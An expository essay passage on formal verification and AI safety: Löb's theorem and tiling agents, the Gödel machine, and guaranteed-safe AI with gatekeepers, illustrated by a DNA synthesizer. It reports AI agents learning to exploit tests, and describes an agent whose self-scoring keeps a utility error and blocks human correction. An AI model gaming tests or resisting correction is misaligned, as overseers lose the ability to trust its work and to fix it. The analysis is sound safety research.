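In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes avoiding infinite sets. He argues that utilities, probabilities and environment models can all come from finite sets, based on an estimate that the universe can hold at most 10^124 bits of information over the next trillion years. For a finite set, "for every x, P(x)" becomes a long list of cases that a program can check, so every statement about the set is decidable in principle and all ties are detectable.

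Hibbard acknowledges that an agent might lack the resources to check the cases. A claim about two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 of them, so in practice people prove such claims from general laws of arithmetic, which hold for infinitely many numbers. A more modest version of the proposal works well when all utilities and probabilities are fractions and there are only a few actions. A program can then compare expected utilities exactly, because for positive denominators a/b > c/d if and only if ad > cb. The plant agent does essentially this. But if the designers rounded the original utilities to get fractions, the agent's action is guaranteed to be best only for the rounded problem, and they need a margin to relate it to the original one.

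### Constructive and classical proofs

Another approach is to rebuild the theory so that every proof that something exists gives a method for finding it. The mathematician Douglas Bridges developed a constructive theory of preference and utility in this way from the 1980s. It replaces the assumption that one of any two options is at least as good as the other with a weaker principle: if a is better than b, then for any third option c, either a is better than c or c is better than b. A program can always find one of these two statements that is true. For example, if a has utility 0.9 and b has 0.5, the program estimates the utility of c to within 0.1. If the estimate is above 0.7, c is better than b, and otherwise a is better than c. The drawback is that some theorems need stronger assumptions, such as a condition that forces the best option to be unique, and somebody has to prove that these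 hold for the agent's utility function.

Designers can instead write an ordinary program that computes estimates and prove classically that its choice is within ε of the best. As with CompCert, the proof may use excluded middle or a maximum point that nobody can compute, because the program never runs the proof. Designers have to write the algorithm separately, and the theorem cannot make an approximate choice exact.

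Proof assistants already contain some of the classical theory. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options with known probabilities for each outcome. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, proved this in Isabelle. Li, in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved it in Lean, including that the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

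If an agent can answer every question about its preferences, its utilities are computable. Let the best outcome have utility 1 and the worst 0. To find the utility of an outcome x, ask whether the agent prefers x or a lottery with a 50% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. If it prefers x, try a 75% chance; if not, try 25%. After ten such questions, the utility is known to within 1/1,024. The reverse does not hold, because the left-right problem has computable utilities but no program can answer all its comparisons. The completeness axiom requires every comparison to have an answer, which is weaker than requiring a program that finds it.

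## Proving that a successor program is safe

The plant agent never changes its own code, so one proof about that code covers every morning it runs. Other agents may write programs that replace them, and then the guarantee has to cover code that doesn't exist yet. A successor is a program that an agent writes or approves to replace or continue itself. Nayebi's definitions assume that a successor inherits its parent's values, but for a real program somebody has to prove that it does.

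### A compiler that compiles itself

Compilers have produced their own successors for decades, and a verified compiler can do so with a guarantee. Suppose a compiler with code C₀ turns programs into faster programs in the same language, and someone has proved that, for every program p, running C₀ on p gives a program that behaves like p.

Running C₀ on its own code produces C₁. By the theorem, C₁ behaves like C₀, so it also turns every program into one that behaves the same. Running C₁ on itself then produces a C₂ that behaves like C₁, and so on. By induction, every later version preserves meaning, and nobody has to read them to check this.

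CakeML's compiler can compile itself, but CompCert can't, because it compiles C and is written in Rocq's language. The induction also fails if the first binary to run contains Thompson's hidden rules, because the theorem about C₀ doesn't apply to that binary.

This loop can only make the compiler faster, because every version behaves like C₀ and so gives the same output for the same input. A compiler that searched for good code until a time limit could gain more, because a faster version would search further. But its theorem would have to allow many outputs for each input, which is risky for the same reason as letting the email server choose the order of messages. A compiler that serves several customers could let one customer's confidential code influence the output it gives another, and every output would still meet the specification.

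### Faster code with a proof of equality

AI agents can now speed up ordinary functions under a similar guarantee. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave agents a Lean function f and asked for a faster f′ with a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every input x. Lean's kernel checks the proof in a fresh copy of the project, so the agent can't alter f or add axioms. Nobody has to write a separate specification, because the old code serves as one.

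The usual alternative to proof is to test the new code, but agents have learned to exploit tests. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the GPU routines that one optimization system had accepted.

One of their functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 the answer is 3, as in 3, 4, 5. The original code tries both taking and skipping each number, so an increasing list of 30 numbers leads to over a billion branches. The agent's version works from the end of the list and records the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts at each position. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the entries from right to left are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the largest is the answer. This version ran more than 4,000 times as fast. To prove the two versions equal, the agent needed a lemma that matches each lookup in the table to a call of the old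 function, for every remaining part of the list and every possible previous number.

The agents found faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 small functions, but the median speedup over all 189 was only about 12%. Ye and colleagues also had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and then optimize them. The agents proved 92 rewrites, and 47 of 51 test scenarios ran faster. The average speedup over all 51 was 12%. The translated programs ran at about an eighth of the originals' speed before optimization and about a seventh after it. Only testing supports the claim that the translations match the originals. The proofs don't cover input and output, and they rely on Lean's compiler and runtime.

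Equality carries over from one rewrite to the next, so a program rewritten a thousand times still computes the original function, including its bugs. An agent that accepts only equal replacements can become faster, but it can never make a different decision from the same information.

### Löb's theorem

A more capable successor should make better decisions than its parent, so the parent can't prove that the two behave alike. The natural alternative is to require both to act only on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

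Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file, and it performs an action only after finding a proof that the action is safe. The proof must be in some theory T, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Someone proposes a successor that follows the same rule but searches for proofs more cleverly. Before installing it, the original system has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe.

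The successor's code shows that the successor performs an action a only if T proves that a is safe. A proof that its actions are safe also needs the step "if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe", which T can't prove in general.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □A abbreviate "T proves A". If T includes basic arithmetic and a program can check its proofs, then T can express □A, because numbers can encode proofs. It also has three properties:

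- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- T proves that □A implies □□A.

Löb's theorem is that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then A". Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences supplies such an L, and T proves that L is equivalent to □L → A. Suppose now that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of these lines:

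1. L → (□L → A), by the choice of L
2. □(L → (□L → A)), by the first property
3. □L → □(□L → A), by the second property
4. □L → (□□L → □A), by the second property again
5. □L → □□L, by the third property
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5
7. □A → A, by assumption
8. □L → A, from lines 6 and 7
9. L, which is equivalent to line 8
10. □L, from line 9 by the first property
11. A, from lines 8 and 10

If A is the statement 0 = 1, then □A → A means that T is consistent. So a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If A is "action a is safe", T cannot prove that a proof of A in T would guarantee that a is safe unless T already proves A.

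The parent could therefore approve the successor only by proving in advance that each action it might take is safe. If it could do that, it would have little use for a cleverer successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) describes the general problem as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable when those versions may be far more intelligent. The difficulty arises even without self-modification. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* raises the question of why an agent that can't trust its own reasoning would think its own continued existence valuable.

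Suppose we loosen the rule and call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. By definition, T then proves "if T proves that a is acceptable, then a is acceptable" for any action a. Löb's theorem implies that T proves every action acceptable, including overwriting the file.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-rewriting program of this kind in 2003, which he called the Gödel machine. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the program's own initial code. The machine rewrites itself when it finds a proof that making a particular change immediately has higher expected utility than continuing to search. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

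Schmidhuber proved that a rewrite is optimal, relative to the axioms, if the machine has proved that making it is better than continuing to search. This is because continuing to search would include finding and using any better rewrite. He also acknowledged that the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove.

Löb's theorem makes this restriction more serious than it sounds. If the new code still contains a proof searcher, that code's value depends on the rewrites it will make later. The machine can prove from the code that each later rewrite will come with a proof of its benefit, but T can't supply the step from the existence of that proof to the conclusion that the rewrite will be beneficial. The optimality theorem still holds, but it covers only the rewrites that the machine proves beneficial.

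### Ways round the obstacle

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent using T₂ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₁, and that successor can approve one that acts on proofs in T, but the sequence stops there. Starting at T₁₀₀ only makes the sequence longer. Adding a theory above all the numbered ones doesn't help, since an agent using it still has to give its successor a numbered theory.

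The successors also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a hydra, a branching tree that grows new branches after each cut. Every way of playing eventually wins. Basic arithmetic can prove this for any one height of hydra, such as 3 or 300, but not for all heights at once. The theory one level higher can, because it includes the assumption that all those separate proofs are correct.

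Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a sequence of theories that doesn't get weaker. Suppose that each theory in an endless sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … has axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true. Adding 1 to every index turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, so it also proves that its own theorems are true, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this by adding a condition to each axiom. T₀'s axioms about T₁ apply only if the number 0 doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, T₁'s axioms about T₂ apply only if 1 doesn't, and so on. Each theory can prove the condition for any particular number but not for all numbers, so shifting the indices no longer works. However, T₀ then proves that set theory is inconsistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe this is false, so an agent that acts on its theorems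 shouldn't be able to prove it.

Their other method, parametric polymorphism, adds to the theory a symbol k for an unspecified natural number. The new axiom is that if k > 0 and the theory proves A, then A holds with k − 1 in place of k. If k is 0, the axiom is trivially true. If all the axioms are true when k is n, then whatever the theory proves is also true when k is n, so the new axiom is true when k is n + 1. By induction, the theory is sound for every value of k.

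If a successor proves an action safe for the next k steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. Someone reasoning outside the theory knows that k can be arbitrarily large, so safety lasts for any number of steps. Inside the theory, however, k has no meaning for the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present the construction as a technical solution that only partly addresses the underlying puzzle.

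### Self-replacement in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a related idea in the proof assistant HOL4. They built on a definition of HOL's formulas, proof rules and meanings inside HOL itself, and on a theorem that every statement those rules prove is true in every model. They then wrote software that constructs a model in which a given statement means the same as it does outside the model. Combining the theorem with this model gives a reflection principle, which is a theorem of the form "if φ is provable, then φ".

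HOL can't prove such principles for itself, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by taking all their subsets or by combining fewer than that many of them. The usual axioms of set theory can't prove that one exists. The proof of φ may not use this assumption, so it can't use the principle either. Assuming n + 1 such cardinals extends the principle to proofs that assume n of them.

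For the operating system, let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any versions it later permits, behaves safely through t updates. The system installs v only with a proof of this statement:

for every t, if t nested cardinals exist, then Safe(t, v).

The designers want to prove the same statement for the original version v₀. For t = 0, they verify everything except the replacement mechanism. To get Safe(t + 1, v₀), they need Safe(t, v) for every v that the mechanism could install. Each such v has a proof of the displayed statement, and the reflection principle turns that proof into Safe(t, v) if t + 1 cardinals exist, one more than the statement itself requires for t updates. So Safe(t + 1, v₀) holds if t + 1 cardinals exist. Later versions can use the same argument about their own successors.

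The full guarantee needs the assumption for every t, which is consistent if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity. A guarantee about one file on a disk then depends on an assumption about infinite sets. This is strange but probably harmless, since set theorists have studied such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction.

The engineering was also difficult. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), most of the unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition work for many types. The earlier theory had not made this problem obvious. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper contains the reflection principle but no working self-replacing system, and they planned to build toy agents in HOL next.

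### Trust short of certainty

Löb's proof concerns statements that T proves. An agent that assigns probabilities can give "if I conclude A, then A is true" a probability of 99.9% without proving it, so the derivation above doesn't apply. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that probabilistic agents avoid the obstacle, but gave no positive result. The paper sketches some positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

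Designers who take this approach give up the guarantee that made proofs attractive. If each successor has an independent 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance that a thousand successors are all sound is about 37%.

### Why the compiler escapes

In the self-compiling compiler example, C₁ transforms text rather than proving theorems, and the original theorem describes the result for every input. The proof therefore never uses a step from "C₁ proved this" to "this is true". The same is true of Ye and colleagues' rewrites, which change the programs but keep the same kernel and logic.

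Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that avoids most of the difficulty this way. It installs an update only if it has a proof that the update is safe until the next replacement and the update leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged. The designers have to establish once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. They can do this in a stronger theory, and induction covers all later versions.

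Milawa, a theorem prover, allows users to replace its checker if they supply a proof that everything the new checker accepts is also provable under the old rules. After any number of replacements, every theorem that the latest checker accepts is therefore provable in the original system. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the argument shows only that theorems provable under the new rules are provable under the old ones, not that they are true. A new checker can find proofs faster but can't prove anything that was unprovable before.

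The escape also works for some agents that change their decisions. Suppose the plant agent's owner offers it a new sensor that is right 90% of the time instead of 80%, and adjusts line 2 of the program to match. Soil is still dry on half of all mornings. The present agent averages 6.8 after a dry reading and 8.0 after a wet one, or 7.4 overall. The new one would average 7.4 and 9.0, or 8.2 overall. The proof that the new agent scores higher is arithmetic about two short programs, and it doesn't refer to any proof the successor will make. But if the new sensor is really right only 60% of the time, the new agent averages 5.8, below the present agent's 7.4, and the replacement was a mistake.

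A successor's goal can be impossible to compare directly with the original program's if the two model the world differently. Suppose the successor measures soil moisture from 0 to 100 instead of classing soil as dry or wet. The old utility table has no entries for 35% moisture, so somebody has to choose a threshold between dry and wet. Every possible threshold agrees with the old table, but each gives a different utility function. Nobody can prove that the successor pursues the same goal until that choice is made, and the proof can't show that the choice was right.

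A successor with a different goal usually scores worse in the comparison, which helps preserve the agent's goal but also blocks corrections to it. Suppose the table contains the typing error from earlier, with 20 points instead of 2 for watering wet soil. The agent waters every morning and scores 14 by its own table. With the error corrected, it would water only after dry readings, which scores 9.2 by the faulty table, so an agent that accepted only provable improvements would keep the error. The repair has to come through a channel that doesn't depend on the agent's own scoring, such as a switch that people control.

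### What no verifier can do

Even without self-reference, there are limits to what anyone can prove about a successor. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly determine, for every program it is given, whether that program has such a property.

The proof uses the same construction as Nayebi's undecidability result. It builds a program that first runs p and then behaves like a program with the property, so the new program has the property exactly when p stops. If programs that loop forever have the property, the second part instead behaves like a program without it, and the new program has the property exactly when p doesn't stop. "Computes the same function as the parent" is a property of this kind.

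A related limit is that if T proves only true statements, there are safe programs that T can't prove safe. Suppose instead that T could prove the safety of every program that never overwrites the file. We could then decide whether any program is safe by running it while searching through T's proofs. If the program is unsafe, it eventually overwrites the file, and if it is safe, the search eventually finds a proof. But no procedure can decide safety for all programs.

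Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a stronger limit that would apply to single actions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Let x record one interaction (an input, the system's output and a policy), and let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that no sound theory can prove a statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" when n is large enough.

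The argument supposes that T proves K(x) > 1,000,000 for some x. A short program could then search through T's proofs until it found one of a statement of this form, and print the x in it. Writing down 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, x has a description of about 10,020 bits, so K(x) can't exceed 1,000,000.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above some level of complexity. This doesn't follow, because the unprovable part of the statement is K(x) > n, the claim that the complexity of x exceeds n. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that a theory can't prove such claims beyond some limit, and his argument works the same way without P(x), the claim that x complies. For example, if a car's policy is to stay below 50 km/h, and x is a record containing a million random bits from a camera and a chosen speed of 30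 km/h, then x is very complex, but proving that it complies takes one comparison. Whenever a program can check a policy on a single record, a successful check proves that the record complies.

Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance, as in proof-carrying code. That is good advice, but if every compliant output had a proof that a fixed checker accepts, that checker would be the complete verifier that Hasan says can't exist.

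The valid limits on proving programs safe apply to methods that must work for every program. Designers can write their own programs with a proof in mind, as producers of proof-carrying code do. No algorithm can decide whether two programs are equal for every pair of programs, but agents still proved 156 faster functions equal to the originals. An agent that accepts only successors with safety proofs will reject some safe programs, and it keeps running its current program when it finds no proof.

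## From a proved program to a safe system in the world

A safety proof for a successor is a theorem about a program. Whether the program harms anyone also depends on the machines it controls and the people who use them. Some researchers think proofs can cover these too. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only guaranteed way for people to control AI systems more intelligent than themselves.

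Some researchers argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program and its proof while people controlled the specification and the checker, as in proof-carrying code. One checker for ordinary mathematics is only 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this arrangement to hardware. They consider an attack in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread the virus with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the data centre, the DNA machine and the drones would each need a proof of safety before acting, so the attack would have to get past all four checks.

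Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from logic that safety without a proof is not enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, anything true in every possible world that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is right for a machine whose surroundings the axioms describe completely. But if the axioms leave something open, such as whether a certain molecule is poisonous, the lack of a proof shows only that the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be ours.

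*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that model. The evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

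### Five premises and a laboratory machine

The argument for provable safety has five premises:

1. Somebody can define the harm in a formal language.
2. Somebody can model the part of the world where the harm would happen.
3. Somebody can prove that the system never causes the harm in that model.
4. The model is accurate enough.
5. The hardware behaves as the model assumes.

A DNA synthesizer, one of the machines in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario, is a good test. It builds strands of DNA letter by letter from four chemical units, A, C, G and T. Pretend that the sequence GATTACA is dangerous (it is not), and that this program controls the machine:

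```
printed := empty
for each letter b in the order:
    if the last 6 letters of printed, followed by b, spell GATTACA, stop
    tell the valves to add b
    printed := printed followed by b
```

We can prove that `printed` never contains GATTACA. It starts empty. If it doesn't contain GATTACA before a pass, a new GATTACA would have to end with the letter just added, and the test rules that out. The same proof works for a long list of forbidden sequences.

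### Defining the harm

People ultimately want the machine never to make DNA that harms anybody. A list of forbidden sequences is a proxy for that goal, a condition that is easier to state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalize, although researchers have proposed definitions, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular testing library for Python, separates four levels in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. For the synthesizer, they are:

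| Level | For the synthesizer |
|---|---|
| property | it never makes DNA that harms people |
| specification | `printed` never contains a listed sequence |
| implementation | the program above |
| reality | the strand in the test tube |

Hatfield-Dodds considers the gap between each level and the next a substantial difficulty. The proof above closes only the gap between the specification and the implementation.

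Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is more optimistic about the gap between what people want and what they write down. Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed mathematically. People would then check only the statements and leave the proofs to a kernel. This saves work when the statement is much shorter than the proof, as it is for Fermat's Last Theorem. But a definition of "harms people" would have to include enough biology to determine which sequences cause disease, and checking it could take longer than writing the program and its proof.

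### Modelling the world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has an adequate symbolic model of the parts of the world where the worst harms would happen. To predict exactly how a new virus affects people, he writes, we would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from a detailed description of a body. One project that mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that rate would produce over a million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving that DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

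The claim that the machine never makes harmful DNA fails first on the premise that we have an adequate model of the world. Someone might write an acceptable definition of harm, but nobody has a model that could determine which sequences meet it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on world models with formal guarantees but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

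A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that he chose too hard a target, because the proposals include narrower goals, such as synthesizers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That is a fair defence of the narrower goals. But Tegmark and Omohundro also write that design software should make only things that are provably safe for humans, and Dickson's objection applies to that broader goal.

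Another reply is that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. A weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v, has energy E = ½mv² + ½kx². Because the spring's force is −kx, E never changes, so the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. The energy plays the role of a loop invariant. Engineers use arguments like this for many machines, but nobody knows of a comparable quantity in the human body that would show a new virus to be harmless.

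Dalrymple and colleagues also propose models that include everything that can happen in the real world, and more, so a system that is safe in every case the model allows is also safe in reality. For the synthesizer, a crude model of this kind treats every sequence as harmful unless it is on an approved list. The machine then prints only approved sequences, and if those are harmless in every use, no model of disease is needed. But the machine would refuse almost everything a researcher might want to make for the first time.

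They suggest the same treatment for people, because an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may be impossible. The model would contain a set of things a person might do, and the proof would have to cover all of them. If the set contains everything people can physically do, no synthesizer is safe, because somebody could find a harmful use for its products. If the set is smaller, somebody has to show that people will stay within it.

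Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One commenter there calls it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible without allowing so much that they prove nothing. Another asks how anybody would build one for human psychology, which an AI might learn to exploit. The approved list shows that models of this kind exist, but also how much they can limit a system's usefulness.

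### Proving that the system is safe in the model

The proof for the synthesizer's program took a few lines, but it would be far harder if a neural network controlled the valves. Hatfield-Dodds considers even models with a few billion parameters far too large for formal tools, and the largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million.

However, the network can propose an order that then goes through the small verified program, instead of controlling the valves directly. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach works however the AI was built, as long as the verifier can establish that the AI's outputs are safe. The theorem about `printed` covers every possible order, including one from a hostile AI.

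Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and replace the network. In their view, neural networks are exceptionally good at learning but have no special advantage after training. Other AI tools could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. The *Singapore Consensus* illustrates how far this might go with the example of a physicist, who can usually write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognizes the physicist's mother the way the physicist does.

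Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI-written verified software but doubts that such code could match machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is best, so the risks of the systems that do those tasks would still need to be dealt with. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control, and by then it might be too late. They therefore hope that a separate AI can extract the knowledge by examining the network from outside.

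Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon find proofs about programs much faster than people. This premise has gained the most support since 2023, including from the compiler proofs of 2026. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs. His doubt was about models and specifications, and proving theorems faster doesn't establish how much DNA is dangerous.

### How accurate the model has to be

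With a list of forbidden sequences, the premises about harm, modelling and proof all hold, but the list is the only part of the argument that represents biology. The machine is harmless only if every harmful sequence contains one on the list, and no theorem about the program can prove that. A dangerous sequence that nobody has discovered yet would pass the test.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model can be wrong and suggest including that uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the real system should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the synthesizer adds 10,000 letters a day, each one a step, and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability is then about 90% after ten days and 3% after a year. The real probability may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't always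 lead to harm, but a 3% guarantee is practically useless. A 99% guarantee after a year would require ε to be about one in 360 million.

The formula also needs a value of ε that holds for the way people use the machine. Ordinary customers might hardly ever order a sequence that the model gets wrong, but an attacker would search for one, so an error rate measured on ordinary orders would be far too low.

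Critics disagree about how ambitious these guarantees are meant to be. Dickson describes the supporters of guaranteed safety as promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can itself involve probabilities of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues' definition confirms. Dickson answers that an estimate that a synthesizer will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less useful than a guarantee that it never will. History also supports him, since he could find no engineered system whose behaviour in the physical world came with a proof.

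Dalrymple and colleagues give two more general replies. One is that an AI can carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if it can predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough world model should be possible too. This doesn't follow, because an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan that might work. The model inside a dangerous AI might also be impossible for people to read or check.

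Their better reply is that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why. But writing down a world model requires that work anyway, and the verifier then checks whether the listed assumptions imply safety. A system that passes this check may still be unsafe if the list is wrong or incomplete.

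### The machine in the room

Suppose a customer orders GATCACA, which isn't forbidden, and a valve fault makes the machine add T instead of C at the fourth letter. The strand in the test tube is now GATTACA, but `printed` still contains GATCACA. The proof is correct, even though the machine has made the forbidden sequence.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, and several sensors whose readings a program can compare. In one attack they discuss, somebody hides a capacitor in a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's design would not reveal the capacitor, because it isn't part of the design. They list provable tamper detection and provably valid sensors among the problems still to solve.

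Even a perfect theorem about a synthesizer doesn't guarantee that the one on the bench matches its description. Dickson points out that a buyer would have to take the machine apart to compare its wiring with the proof, and that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer running it at all. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspections. Supporters of provable safety largely agree. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it is about the system in question.

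The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection in 1988. He argued that people can prove theorems about algorithms because algorithms are abstract, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and no proof can guarantee what a physical process will do. Fetzer was right that no theorem is about the synthesizer itself. A verified stack like the one that counts words extends the theorem down to a description of the circuit, but not to the physical circuit.

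A theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system is safe" can still be informative about a physical machine. If the machine does harm, at least one of the assumptions must be false, so investigators know where to look. The probability of harm is also at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails, even if the failures are related. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the list misses a sequence somebody orders, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a valve fault produces a forbidden sequence, and a 1 in a million chance that the proof checker has a relevant bug. If those are the only assumptions, the chance of harm is at most about 0.0011. The first of these invented numbers would be very hard to estimate in practice. With these numbers, improving the checker would barely reduce the risk, while improving the list could reduce it a lot.

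Other branches of engineering also work with assumptions of this kind, and nobody has proved that any particular bridge will stand. Still, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of bridges later helped cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show how much verification leaves out. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software, but the proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Still, ten fewer failures in every hundred missions would be well worth having.

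### One layer of defence

Some specialists in formal methods make a more modest claim for proofs. They want to verify the ordinary software around an AI system, such as the programs that control who can log in to a computer, and to accept the AI's work only if it comes with a proof. They don't try to prove that the AI has good values or is safe in every respect. If the proofs and their checkers are sound, an attacker can no longer exploit a mismatch between the code and its specification. The remaining weaknesses are errors in the specification and side channels, such as the timing leaks described earlier.

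Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A login program could provably meet that specification and still admit someone who had blackmailed an employee for a password. The theorem would still be true, and other defences, such as limits on what each employee can do, would have to contain the intruder.

The synthesizer could likewise have several layers. The verified program checks the order, a second machine reads a sample of each finished strand, and a person confirms who the customer is. Reading the finished strand would catch the valve fault, which the theorem doesn't cover. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail in one case in a million. But if both layers use the same list of forbidden sequences, a sequence missing from the list gets past both.

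Ammann's plan includes a similar layer, run-time monitoring, which checks whether observations still fit the world model while the system is running. The commenter who dismissed sound models thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one depends on assumptions, and monitoring can detect when one of them has stopped being true.

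Formally verified software has been tested against attackers in one similar setting. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, put verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles. According to Ammann, the components withstood sustained attacks by teams of testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. These tests support the claim that attackers couldn't take over the verified parts, but not that the helicopter was safe to fly.

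### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple and his colleagues' largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 to show that AI could be useful in critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

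The programme has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why he cancelled the part that would have trained specialized AI systems to use the programme's tools. General AI models had improved much faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools themselves. Ammann, who took over as director, writes in the May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely".

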